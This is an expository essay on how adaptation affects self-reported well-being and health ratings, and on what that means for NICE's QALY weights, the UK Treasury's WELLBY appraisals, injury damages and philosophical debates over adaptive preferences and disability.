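That is a gain of 1.2 points without any treatment. A randomly chosen comparison group would show the same gain, so researchers can subtract it. Patients who know they are getting the real treatment may still report more improvement than they feel. This is a reason to hide from patients whether they are getting it, though that is rarely possible with talking therapy.

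### The influences compared

The table shows the influences in points on the 0 to 10 scale. For mood, the conversion counts one standard deviation as 1.9 points, which is the spread in the German panel and similar to that of Gallup's ladder ratings. It also treats every step of the scale as equally large. Fabian and colleagues (2024) describe a long dispute about this assumption, but cite an influential 2004 study that found it makes little difference to research on life satisfaction. The figures for income and unemployment compare different people. Blank cells mean there is no comparable figure.

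| Influence | Size in points | Duration | Does it plausibly change latent satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, in the early small experiments | 1.9 to 4.8 | | Briefly, at most |
| Mood, in nine larger experiments | About 0.3 | | Briefly, at most |
| Weather, in almost a million answers | None found | | No |
| Dating question first | | | No |
| Political questions first | −0.6 | Traces about 16 questions later | Probably not |
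| Political questions, then one about personal life | Less than 0.1 in size | | Probably not |
| Random error in a single answer | About 1.0 either way | Can change within an hour | No |
| Interview method | | | No |
| World Values Survey instead of Gallup, African countries | +1.8 | | No |
| Gratitude exercise | | | Possibly |
| Successful treatment for depression | | | Yes |
| Half the income | −0.29 | | Yes |
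| Unemployment | −0.82 | Mostly while out of work | Yes |

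## Whose ratings health agencies and treasuries use

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare drugs that relieve pain with drugs that prolong life, so it needs a number for how bad each condition is. People who live with a condition usually rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do. Whom the service asks can therefore determine which treatments patients get.

### How a condition gets its number

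Health agencies often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health gets a weight below 1, and a weight of 0 means the year is as bad as being dead. Ten years with a condition weighted at 0.6 count as 6 QALYs.

NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should offer, gets its weights in two steps. Patients first describe their health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Cooper, in *Better data for better decisions*, explains that they rate themselves in five areas, including mobility, self-care, usual activities and pain. The fifth is anxiety or depression. The older version offers three answers in each area, making 243 combinations, and the newer one offers five, making 3,125.

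Members of the public then supply the weights, traditionally through time trade-offs like those in the colostomy study, although most of them have never had the conditions they are valuing. Researchers ask about a selection of combinations and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The result is a *value set*, which converts any patient's questionnaire answers into a single number.

NICE requires valuation studies to reflect the general population. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, agencies in Canada, France, the Netherlands and Spain also use value sets from their own populations. Sweden's drug-pricing agency has instead preferred weights from people with the condition.

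The usual argument for asking the public is that they pay for the health service and might need any of its treatments. But patients know what their condition is like, and healthy people can badly misjudge it, as they did in the dialysis study.

Using the public's ratings doesn't keep adaptation out of the weights entirely, because patients still describe their own health in the questionnaire. A chemotherapy patient who has swapped gardening for reading may report no problems with his "usual activities", and the value set then assigns him the same weight as someone who has lost nothing in that area.

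### A cure or ten more years

Suppose patients rate a condition at 0.9 and the public rates it at 0.6. A cure that gives someone ten years in full health instead of ten years with the condition is worth 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 QALY on the patients' rating and 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 on the public's. Now suppose someone with the condition will die without a heart operation, which would give them ten more years of life but leave the condition as it is. The operation is worth 9 QALYs on the patients' rating and 6 on the public's.

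To see how this affects decisions, suppose the cure costs £80,000 and the operation £240,000:

| | Patients' rating (0.9) | Public's rating (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | 1 QALY, at £80,000 each | 4 QALYs, at £20,000 each |
| Ten more years of life | 9 QALYs, at about £27,000 each | 6 QALYs, at £40,000 each |

NICE now uses thresholds of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. At the upper limit, an agency that used the public's rating would pay for the cure but not the operation, and one that used the patients' rating would do the reverse.

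No other rating avoids the problem. If the weight is w, the cure is worth 10 × (1 − w) and the extra years are worth 10 × w, so the two always add up to 10. A higher rating therefore raises the value of keeping disabled people alive and lowers the value of curing them by the same amount. At any weight below 1, ten more years for a disabled person count for less than ten more years for someone in full health.

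England made a similar change in 2026, although NICE still uses the public's ratings. Its old value set dated from the 1990s, and NICE proposed to replace it because the population, medicine and people's awareness of health had changed. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. NICE reports that when researchers applied the new value set to past decisions, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for medicines that don't affect length of life. With that increase, a medicine that used to cost £25,000 per QALY would now cost almost £40,000. Medicines that extend the lives of people with conditions other than cancer mostly became more cost-effective.

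We would expect this pattern if the new value set gives higher weights to poor health. In *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, the research organisation OHE likewise expects life-extending treatments to do better on average than those that improve quality of life. NICE accepts that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but defends the change as an improvement in its methods. The new weights may describe the public's views more accurately and still make it harder for some disabled people to get treatment.

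In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurer for older and some disabled Americans, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The ban extends to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of a disability. It protects disabled people from having an extra year of life counted as 0.6 of a year in full health, but it leaves Medicare without a common measure for comparing treatments as different as a painkiller and a heart operation.

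An agency could also count every extra year of life as a full year, whatever the person's health, and use the public's weights only for improvements in quality. The cure in the example would then be worth 4 QALYs and the operation 10, so disabled people would do well in both decisions. But an operation that both gave someone ten more years and cured them would also be worth 10, because being free of the condition during those years would add no QALYs.

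### Which kinds of adaptation should count

Menzel, Dolan, Richardson and Olsen (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, asked whether adaptation makes patients' ratings a morally questionable basis for allocating resources. They separated adaptation into its basic elements, since there may be good reason to count some and not others.

Several people with the same spinal injury might all rate their health at 0.9 for different reasons. One has learned to drive an adapted car and goes wherever she likes. There is little reason to discount her rating, because she has regained part of what she lost. Another has given up climbing for chess and enjoys it as much. He has lost an option he used to value, but his new goal is his own, and an agency that ignored that goal would be judging his life by an ambition he no longer has.

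In other cases, the patients' ratings are harder to defend. Someone who has been in pain so long that she has forgotten life without it can't compare her condition with full health very well. Someone who denies how little he can do is wrong about the facts. And if a patient has only changed what she means by a rating of 0.9, nothing about her life or her feelings has improved. De Hond and colleagues report that some researchers want to treat this last kind of change as measurement error, because they think only a true change in quality of life should matter for health spending.

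Lowered expectations are the hardest case because a patient who says "I can't complain, at my age" may really be satisfied. Whether an agency should count his satisfaction depends on which theory of welfare is right.

A rating of 0.9 doesn't show which of these things has happened. Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, therefore argue that the values should show how patients adapted. One reason to agree is that adapting takes time. Suppose a patient's health is worth 0.4 in the first year after an injury, 0.6 in the second, 0.8 in the third and 0.9 from then on. Her first ten years add up to 8.1 QALYs, so an immediate cure would be worth 1.9 QALYs over that period, almost twice the 1 QALY implied by the final rating of 0.9.

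Researchers could also describe this process to members of the public before asking for their trade-offs. People would then know that most patients get used to the condition, and could decide how much that should count. Their answers would depend heavily on the description, though. A healthy person might answer differently after hearing that patients "find new interests" than after hearing that they "learn to expect less".

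Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argued for measuring patients' experience directly. Citing that work, Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) explain in *Sick but satisfied* that valuation studies typically describe a health state without indicating how people experience living in it. Respondents therefore have to guess, and they often guess badly. Researchers could avoid this guesswork by recording how patients feel from day to day.

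But experience measures would assign little value to treatments for conditions that barely affect patients' mood, even if patients would give up a lot to be cured. *Thinking about it* investigated this discrepancy with 1,173 internet and telephone surveys in the United States. People's time trade-offs were related to how often, and how intensely, they had negative thoughts about their health. If a woman would give up years of life because thoughts about her illness keep troubling her, an occasional question about her mood might miss something real, which would be a reason to measure experience in more detail. But a question about giving up years of life may also make people dwell on the thoughts they have when they are most worried. The study concludes that perhaps none of the proposed methods captures these thoughts very well.

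Measuring experience doesn't resolve the conflict between valuing cures and valuing longer lives either. If patients feel almost as good as healthy people, their lives get a weight close to 1. Saving their lives then counts nearly as much as saving anyone else's, but curing them counts for very little.

### What the UK Treasury does with a harm that fades

For many effects outside health, the UK Treasury bases its valuations on reports from people who have lived through the change. It measures these effects in well-being-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, a policy that raises one person's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth £2,600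 a year.

HM Treasury tells analysts to account for adaptation by estimating how long an effect lasts. In one of its invented examples, a support programme raises people's satisfaction by 0.8 points during its eight weeks and by 0.6 points for the rest of the year. The average gain over the year is 0.63 points, so at £2,000 a person the programme costs about £3,200 per WELLBY.

The same method can greatly reduce the value of preventing a lasting harm. In their 2005 working paper, Oswald and Powdthavee estimated that severe disability lowers satisfaction by 0.60 points at first and by 0.37 points in the fourth year, on a scale from 1 to 7. On a scale from 0 to 10, those losses are equivalent to 1.0 and 0.62 points. The later version found a slightly smaller recovery, which would make the fourth-year loss 0.68 points. The table shows the undiscounted loss over ten years if people don't adapt,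 if they recover as much as the working paper estimated, and if they recover fully.

| Loss of satisfaction | WELLBYs lost in ten years | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point every year | 10 | £130,000 |
| 1.0 point, shrinking to 0.62 in the fourth year and staying there | 7.0 | £90,000 |
| 1.0 point, shrinking to nothing in the fourth year | 2 | £26,000 |

If people's satisfaction really recovers fully after a lifelong injury, a government that counted only satisfaction would spend at most £26,000 to prevent one. If they have only changed how they use the rating scale, the right limit would be £130,000.

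Appraisals of this kind direct money towards harms that people don't get used to. HM Treasury lists unemployment, noise and disagreeable working conditions as such harms, and says that people adapt little to things that regularly draw their attention. Spending this way makes sense if satisfaction is what matters and the evidence of adaptation is good. But HM Treasury cites the dialysis study by Riis and colleagues as evidence that people adapt to regular medical treatment, although that study had no ratings from before the patients fell ill.

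People may also adapt at different speeds. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* raises the ethical concern that a measure that reflects adaptation will value the same illness differently in different groups. For example, if older people recover their satisfaction faster than younger people after the same injury, a government that uses WELLBYs has less reason to protect older people from that injury.

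Predictions don't always exaggerate a harm. HM Treasury describes a study for the company Anglian Water that compared the life satisfaction of customers who had and had not been flooded. The results implied that sewage flooding inside a home cost about £145,000 per property, while a survey that asked customers about hypothetical floods implied only £101,500. The comparison is rough, because both figures depend on several assumptions and the survey asked about reducing a risk, whereas the satisfaction data came from actual floods.

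The UK government doesn't use WELLBYs for most illnesses and disabilities. HM Treasury tells analysts to keep using established methods where they exist, including those for health, and *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's main guide to appraisal, measures effects on quality of life in QALYs. So the government relies mainly on the public's predictions when it values an illness, but can use people's experience when it values the loss of a job. *The Green Book (2026)* notes that well-being values come from previous experience and warns that surveys of what people would pay can be unreliable, but its own value for a QALY comes from such surveys.

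The February 2026 edition of the Green Book refers readers to the supplementary guidance for the value of a WELLBY. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) reproduces an exchange in Parliament on 23 June 2026, in which an MP asked whether the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, planned to update that guidance. She mentioned the 2021 guidance and the new Green Book but didn't announce a revision.

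### Damages that decline over the years

Courts face a similar question when they decide how much a negligent driver owes someone he has disabled. In the same working paper, Oswald and Powdthavee proposed that payments for emotional harm should fall as the victim adapts.

Suppose a woman's well-being depends on her income and her health. Before the injury her income was y. Afterwards she can't work and receives z from the government, and her disability lowers her well-being by D. If v(y) is the well-being she gets from an income of y, the court should choose the annual payment c so that

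v(z + c) = v(y) + D

Her new income must make up for both her lost earnings and her unhappiness. If D shrinks over time, c shrinks too. She is owed more if she used to earn more, and each extra pound of government support reduces the payment by a pound.

To put a price on D, Oswald and Powdthavee compared the effects of disability and income on life satisfaction. In their simplest estimates, an extra £1,000 a year went with 0.008 more points on the 1 to 7 scale, so it would take £125,000 a year to raise someone's satisfaction by one point. Applying that price to their estimates of adaptation gives these annual payments, not counting lost earnings:

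| Earlier years of disability, out of the last three | Moderate disability | Severe disability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £75,000 | £154,000 |
| 1 | £63,000 | £148,000 |
| 2 | £52,000 | £143,000 |
| 3 | £40,000 | £137,000 |

These sums are many times larger than those judges were using, mainly because extra money adds so little to people's satisfaction, as the Swedish lottery study also found. When Oswald and Powdthavee compared people only with themselves over time, the estimated losses were smaller but the payments were even larger, so the estimated effect of income must have been smaller still. If doubtful estimates of the effect of income can change an award this much, the figures are too uncertain for a court to use directly. Oswald and Powdthavee offer a method and say they are not writing a handbook for lawyers.

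The decline is also uncertain. The annual payment for a moderate disability falls by £35,000 between the first row and the last. If disabled people had started to use the satisfaction scale differently but had not become more satisfied, the court would be underpaying them by that amount every year.

Courts could add up the expected payments and award a lump sum, rather than send a smaller cheque each year as the claimant adapts. If the amounts were based on averages, claimants wouldn't lose money by working hard at their recovery or gain any by acting miserable. Judges may struggle with the statistics, but Oswald and Powdthavee point out that judges already hear evidence from economists in pay discrimination cases.

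Oswald and Powdthavee also respond to the traditional view that courts should compensate people only for physical incapacity and lost earnings. They argue that judges already have to set an amount for pain and suffering, and that emotional damage may matter as much to people as physical damage. These are good reasons to include unhappiness in an award, but they don't show that unhappiness is the only thing courts should compensate besides financial loss.

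Someone who loses the use of her legs loses a capacity as well as some happiness. Ten years later she may be in good spirits, but she still can't walk because of what the driver did. If he had stolen a painting from her, he would still owe it to her after she stopped missing it. On this view, her compensation for the injury shouldn't shrink as her mood improves. The colostomy patients give this view some support, because many of them would have given up part of their lives to be cured even though their moods were good.

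If losing a capacity matters apart from its effect on satisfaction, the loss is hard to price, because satisfaction data can't provide the figure. Courts could use a fixed tariff for each type of injury, or ask what people would give up to keep the capacity. They would also have to avoid paying twice, because a claimant who can't walk is unhappy partly about not being able to walk. A court could pay a fixed amount for the capacity and a declining amount for grief, frustration and pain. Oswald and Powdthavee's method would then set only the declining amount, and a claimant who was content again after three years would still be owed the fixed amount.

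## When a contented report should be discounted

Two people might both rate their satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10. One is a teacher who has used a wheelchair since a car accident ten years ago. She lives in a flat with a lift and sees her friends most weeks. The other is a farm labourer who owns no land, eats one proper meal a day and has never seen a doctor. Many people would believe the teacher and worry about the labourer. But both have adjusted to having fewer options than other people, so it isn't obvious what justifies treating their ratings differently.

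If both are sincere and use the scale in the same way, they are equally satisfied. Anyone who discounts the labourer's answer then has to argue that his satisfaction is poor evidence of how well his life is going. Some philosophers who argue this point to how he came to be satisfied, and others to the life he is satisfied with.

### How the satisfaction came about

The social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) popularized the idea of adaptive preferences, which are preferences or attitudes that people form by adjusting to restricted options. His example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains that Elster objected to the cause of the fox's attitude. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, without thinking about it. Elster did not object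 in this way to people who deliberately change what they want, as a Stoic might.

On Elster's test, whether to discount a person's satisfaction depends on how it came about. Suppose the teacher used to love running, decided after the accident that longing for it was making her miserable, and joined a choir instead. Her satisfaction passes the test, but it would fail if her interest in running had simply faded once she couldn't run. The labourer's satisfaction passes if he once wanted a field of his own, considered his chances and gave up the wish to spare himself disappointment. It fails if he never wanted one because nobody in his family had ever owned land.

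It is unclear why a contented report should be discounted because the person's preferences changed without their noticing. Most people who dreamed of playing professional football stop wanting it without much reflection, and few would say their lives are going worse than they believe. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects Elster's account partly because few of anyone's preferences would pass his test.

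L. W. Sumner offers a different test in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He thinks people's welfare consists in being happy with their lives, provided their happiness is informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning more facts wouldn't change how they feel about their lives. It is autonomous if their values are their own and not the result of indoctrination or manipulation. Sumner would accept what people say about their lives unless there is reason to think one of these conditions fails.

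The teacher meets both conditions. She remembers what walking is like, and nobody trained her to expect little. The labourer may be satisfied only because he believes his employer keeps honest records of his debts, or because he learned as a child that his family deserves its position. If so, Sumner can discount his 8 and accept hers.

But a poor labourer need not be ignorant or indoctrinated. Suppose he has worked in the city, knows what other workers earn and what the law entitles him to, has thought hard about his life and is still satisfied with it. Sumner would have to accept his rating of 8. Sumner would also have to discount a rating of 8 from a paralysed patient who is cheerful only because her doctor has hidden a bad prognosis from her.

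It can also be hard to say how satisfied someone would be if they were informed, because the answer depends on which facts they learn. Learning the truth about his debts might lower the labourer's rating to 4, while learning about a famine in the next district might raise it to 9. It is harder still to say how satisfied he would be without indoctrination, because he could have had many other upbringings, each giving him different values.

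### What the person is able to do and be

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge how well people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are really able to do and be. A man fasting for religious reasons may eat as little as a starving man, but only the fasting man has the capability to be well fed. Sen prefers this standard to satisfaction because hardship can limit even "what we dare to desire" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). For Nussbaum, an adaptive preference is worrying only if the person has settled for something worse than a real good.

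By this standard, the labourer is doing badly however he feels, because he can't eat properly or see a doctor. How well the teacher is doing depends on the wording of the list. Nussbaum once included "the exercise of the five senses" among the capabilities that everyone needs to flourish, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. Since about 2000 she has used broader wording, under which any combination of senses is enough. A list that required "being able to walk" would likewise count against the teacher, but one that required "being able to get around" wouldn't, as long as buildings have lifts.

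Nussbaum can count wheelchair use as mobility without counting one meal a day as adequate nourishment, because a wheelchair can get the teacher to her classroom, while nothing can replace food. This difference is a reply to the suspicion that she reworded her list to get the answer she wanted. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman argue that most good things in life come in many forms, and that most people have more opportunities to enjoy them than they can use. A blind person, for example, may get as much from music as other people get from music and painting together.

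Suppose there are ten activities the teacher could enjoy and she has time for three. If her injury rules out four, she can still choose three from the other six and may be no worse off. This example also helps answer an argument by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. He reasons that if each disability were neutral by itself, having all of them would be neutral too, which is impossible to believe. But losses can be very harmful together even if each would be harmless by itself. Losing any four of the ten activities may not harm the teacher, while losing nine would leave her with only one.

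The teacher still has less in reserve than other people, so a broken lift or the choir's move to a building with stairs would leave her closer to having too little. Wasserman and Asch accept that disability can make a good life less secure in this way, even for people who are now doing as well as anyone else.

Sen would give the teacher's satisfaction less weight. In his lecture *Equality of What?*, he imagined a disabled man who was as happy as other people because of his cheerful disposition. Sen thought the man still had a claim to extra resources because he needed them to do things that others could do without help. By the same reasoning, the teacher's rating of 8 does not excuse her school from providing a ramp.

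Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. The teacher may be completely right about how well her life is going, and the school may still owe her a ramp. Likewise, an employer can't justify low wages by pointing to the labourer's contentment, even if the labourer is right about his own life.

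Judging people by a list can seem disrespectful because it allows outsiders to overrule them. Terlazzo argues that people are owed two kinds of respect and that Nussbaum's account provides for only one. In *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader tries to reduce this problem by using a less demanding standard and considering what people would want in better conditions. She treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, developed in conditions that make flourishing difficult, and would probably change in better ones. Outsiders should treat a preference that seems to meet these criteria as a suspected case to discuss with the person.

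Khader's test covers people whom Elster's misses, such as a wife who eats less than everyone else in her household because she has worked out that she needs her in-laws' goodwill. Unlike the fox, she does this knowingly, but Khader's test still covers her because she would probably eat more if she had her own income.

The labourer's acceptance of one meal a day fails Khader's test if he would want more once he had regular food and wages. A monk who eats just as little passes if he would keep doing so with plenty of food available. The teacher passes too, because she can flourish in her present life. Her preferences might change if she could walk again, but calling that "better conditions" would assume that disability is worse, which is the point in dispute.

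Khader's test is about preferences, but the labourer only said that he was satisfied. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports her general approach but argues for distinguishing between the different attitudes that development writers call adaptive preferences. The labourer might be satisfied with his life and still accept a field and a regular wage as soon as someone offered them. His satisfaction would then have adapted to poverty, but he wouldn't prefer to be poor, and nobody would have to overrule him to help him.

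### Accepting both reports

On a plain life-satisfaction theory, both people are doing well because they are satisfied. We then don't have to tell the labourer that he is wrong about his own life, but the theory has odd consequences. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) objects that people could then determine how well their lives are going at any time and for any reason. If the labourer decided tomorrow that his life was excellent as long as the river kept flowing, it would be excellent even if he were hungry. The theory also has trouble with babies, who can't judge their lives as a whole but can clearly be better or worse off.

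The proposals conflict most over unusual cases. The table shows whether, under each proposal, the 8 is a fair sign of how well the person's life is going.

| | Teacher who chose new interests | Teacher whose old interests faded | Labourer taught to accept his place | Labourer who knows his options and has thought about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sumner | Yes | Yes, if she is informed | No | Yes |
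| Nussbaum and Sen | Only if she can do what matters | Only if she can do what matters | No | No |
| Khader | Yes | Yes | No, if he would want more in better conditions | No, if he would want more in better conditions |
| Plain life-satisfaction theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the capability standard discounts both labourers' reports regardless of what they would want in better conditions. It does so because it assumes hunger is bad for people even if they don't mind it, and few would deny that. The parallel claim about the teacher is that being unable to walk is bad for her even if she doesn't mind it. Barnes thinks people have believed this without good evidence.

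### Barnes's argument

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes defends the *mere-difference view* of physical disability, on which being disabled doesn't by itself make a person's life worse or better. On the rival *bad-difference view*, disability would tend to make lives worse even in a society without prejudice or barriers against disabled people. Barnes writes in *Precis of The Minority Body* that her view is compatible with physical disability "often or always causing some degree of harm".

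Her argument about testimony can be set out in five steps:

1. Many disabled people say that they value being disabled. What people say about their own lives is normally good evidence, so this supports the mere-difference view.
2. Critics reply that these people have adaptive preferences. On the account Barnes takes from Sen and Nussbaum, that means that their options were restricted and that they came to prefer something worse.
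3. Restricted options aren't enough to make a preference suspect. Men can't become pregnant or give birth, but nobody discounts their contentment for that reason.
4. The critics therefore need to show that being disabled is worse. They can't simply assume this, because it is the question that the testimony was supposed to help answer.
5. Without independent evidence that disability is bad, the testimony should stand. Dismissing it is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*, in which people are not given due credence because they belong to a stigmatised group.

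The same argument would not justify accepting the labourer's report, because plenty of independent evidence shows that hunger is bad for people. It makes them ill and shortens their lives, and people who have been hungry and then well fed rarely choose to go back to being hungry. Barnes can therefore believe the teacher and discount the labourer's report without being inconsistent.

Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, likewise argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences justifies a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives. This argument still allows us to doubt an individual's report when we have a specific reason to.

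Lowered expectations are less of a reason to discount testimony that isn't about satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed assistants to reposition her every 20 minutes. She described running a therapy practice, owning her home, making art by mouth and taking a blender to dinner so that she could eat with friends. Someone with an objective theory of welfare could check these facts, which would be true even if her expectations had fallen.

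### Replies to Barnes

Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo agree that disabled people's testimony is often trustworthy, but they think Barnes's fourth step may also count against her own position. In their review of her book *The Minority Body* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they suggest that if critics can't assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, Barnes can't assume the opposite, in which case neither side could use the testimony.

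Barnes could answer that we normally believe people until we have a reason to doubt them. This seems right for the teacher's claim that she is satisfied. It is less convincing for a claim that the accident hasn't made her life worse, because she would have to know how her life would have gone without it. The dialysis patients seem to have been poor judges of a similar question, although they apparently overestimated how much their illness had reduced their happiness.

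In *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, Hiller (2023) tries to supply the independent evidence Barnes asks for. He reviews the research and concludes that disabled people have lower well-being on average, that the difference lasts, and that it probably isn't due entirely to ableism. He infers that the mere-difference view is most likely false, but stresses that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives.

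The research relies on disabled people's own ratings, so Hiller isn't ignoring what they say. If Barnes counts the testimony of people who value their disabilities, she should also count the ratings of those who are less satisfied. Hiller says that he has chronic migraines and that most of the harm they do him has nothing to do with ableism.

Hiller's case is weakest on what causes the lower average. Panel surveys can show that satisfaction fell after a disability began, but newly disabled people also meet prejudice, badly designed buildings and reluctant employers. Nobody has surveyed a society without these problems, and philosophers don't agree on what such a society would be like.

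Some of the difference could come from *transition costs*, the costs of changing from one way of life to another. Suppose that people rate their lives at 7.5 before an injury, 4 in the first year after it, 5.5 in the second, 7 in the third and 7.5 from then on. If a survey includes ten people from each of the first three years and 70 from later years, their average is

(10 × 4 + 10 × 5.5 + 10 × 7 + 70 × 7.5) / 100 = 6.9

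The survey would show a loss of 0.6 points, even though nobody is worse off once they have adjusted. Campbell and Stramondo point out that no equivalent benefits offset the costs of transition, so disabled people would probably have lower average well-being even without ableism. If Hiller is right that the difference lasts, transition costs can't explain all of it. But people born with a disability don't have to make the transition, and Hiller does find a smaller loss for some congenital disabilities.

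Transition costs also matter to a moral objection to the mere-difference view. As *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* reports, critics argue that if the view were true, causing disability would be permissible and removing it would be wrong. Barnes replies that causing a disability is usually wrong for other reasons. It interferes with someone's life without their consent, they may turn out to hate being disabled, and they have to bear the transition costs.

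Critics can remove some of these reasons by changing the example to a drug that would painlessly make a newborn deaf. The baby has no established way of life to lose, yet most people would still think it wrong to give the drug. Barnes suggests that people react this way because they already believe disability is bad, so their reaction is no extra evidence for that belief. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu answer that it is legitimate to judge a theory by its most extreme consequences. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says they have misunderstood her view. Reactions to imaginary drugs seem unlikely to resolve the disagreement, and evidence about how deaf people's lives go should carry more weight.

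The wish for a cure is harder for Barnes to set aside, because it comes from disabled people themselves. If the teacher would have an operation to walk again, she presumably thinks walking would be better for her. The colostomy patients who would trade months of life for a normal bowel seem to think something similar. But wanting something better doesn't show that someone's life is going badly, any more than a well-paid doctor's wish for a rise shows that she is poor.

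Whether disabled people want a cure also depends on what it would change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most people with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, would probably welcome a cure for the narrowing of the spine that it can cause, but many would refuse growth hormones. Many autistic people would welcome a cure for epilepsy but oppose therapy meant to make their behaviour look normal. Some people may hesitate because losing a disability, like acquiring one, requires a difficult adjustment.

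Presumably few destitute labourers would hesitate in this way over an offer of land. If a survey confirmed this, the answers of the people concerned would give us a reason to treat the two reports differently, without relying on a list of capabilities.

### Campbell and Stramondo's intermediate view

Campbell and Stramondo argue in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017) that most disabilities are neutral in themselves. Being unable to walk, for example, is neither good nor bad for a person when considered apart from its effects and everything else in that person's life. But disabilities are "high-impact traits", which affect what people do, whom they meet and how others treat them. These effects are large and vary so much that Campbell and Stramondo reject simple generalisations about them.

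The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives an example of how generalisations can fail. Suppose a disability makes 40% of people worse off, makes 40% better off and leaves 20% about the same. It would then be false to say that the disability probably makes a person worse off, probably makes them better off or probably makes no difference. The average effect could still be negative if the people made worse off lost more than the others gained.

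Campbell and Stramondo also doubt that we can know how a disabled person's life would have gone without the disability. She might have flourished, or she might have been hit by a bus. Hiller replies that nobody knows whether a particular smoker would have developed lung cancer without cigarettes, but large studies still showed that smoking causes it. He is right that ignorance about individuals doesn't prevent us from estimating averages. The analogy isn't perfect, because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a good life the way doctors agree on what counts as lung cancer.

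The remaining disagreement may be small. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that the best version of the bad-difference view is only that a person is likely to be worse off with a disability than without one. Campbell and Stramondo accept a similar claim and propose defining the bad-difference view so that people who accept that claim can still agree with Barnes.

A negative average effect would not be a reason to discount the teacher's report. Suppose people with her injury average 6.5 and she reports 8. Unless something suggests she is mistaken, the simplest explanation is that she is doing better than most of them.

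### Reasonable satisfaction with a bad life

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that to be satisfied with your life is to see it as good enough, and that there is often no single correct standard for what is good enough. You may reasonably feel satisfied with your life after thinking about Tiny Tim, the poor and disabled boy in *A Christmas Carol*, and just as reasonably feel less satisfied after thinking about George Clooney, although nothing in your life has changed. This problem affects everyone's satisfaction, including that of people who are rich and healthy.

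People's moral beliefs also influence the standard they choose. The labourer may think that a man with healthy children ought to be grateful, while an ambitious surgeon may think that satisfaction would make her lazy. Neither has to be wrong about any fact. If the labourer wants more than anything for his daughter to go to school and knows that she never will, his life is going badly by his own priorities, even if he is satisfied with it because he thinks complaining is undignified.

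If x is how well someone's life is going by their own priorities, and t is the level they regard as good enough, they are satisfied when x is at least t. If the accident lowered the teacher's x from 8 to 6 and her t is 5, she was satisfied before it and still is. If the labourer's x is 3 and his t is 2, he is satisfied too. A rating from 0 to 10 gives more detail than a yes or no, but people still need a standard to decide what counts as an 8.

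Haybron's objection is a problem for both Sumner and the plain theory, because someone can have a low t without being ignorant or indoctrinated. But it doesn't justify singling out the labourer, because the teacher's satisfaction and the surgeon's dissatisfaction also depend on partly arbitrary standards.

The problem is less serious for affect. Hunger feels unpleasant whether the labourer compares himself with a landlord or with a beggar, and he can't make a hungry afternoon pleasant by deciding to judge it generously. Comparisons do affect people's feelings, since envy hurts and gratitude is often enjoyable. But then the experience itself has changed, which matters on any theory that counts pleasure as good.

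It therefore makes sense to ask both people how their days feel. If the labourer is hungry and anxious for much of the day, a hedonist has a reason to discount his score of 8 without appealing to capabilities. If his days are as pleasant as the teacher's, a hedonist has to say that he is currently doing as well as she is, though Sen would still disagree.

### Which premises the data can test

Researchers could test part of Sumner's information condition by telling a random half of a group of labourers what the law entitles them to and what nearby employers pay, then comparing both halves' satisfaction a year later. A lasting drop among the informed labourers would show that their earlier satisfaction had depended on not knowing. It wouldn't show whether they had learned that their lives were going badly or had only come to envy better-paid workers.

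Researchers could also test Khader's condition about better circumstances. If a charity gave out land or guaranteed wages by lottery, they could check whether the winners came to want more than the losers did. But people adapt to comfort as well as to hardship, so the winners' new preferences would be no more free of adaptation than their old ones. Treating the new preferences as the better guide requires a judgement about which conditions are good for people.

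To apply Elster's test, researchers would need to interview people regularly, starting before they lost an option, to see whether they deliberately gave up wanting it. This would be difficult because people often don't know why their desires changed.

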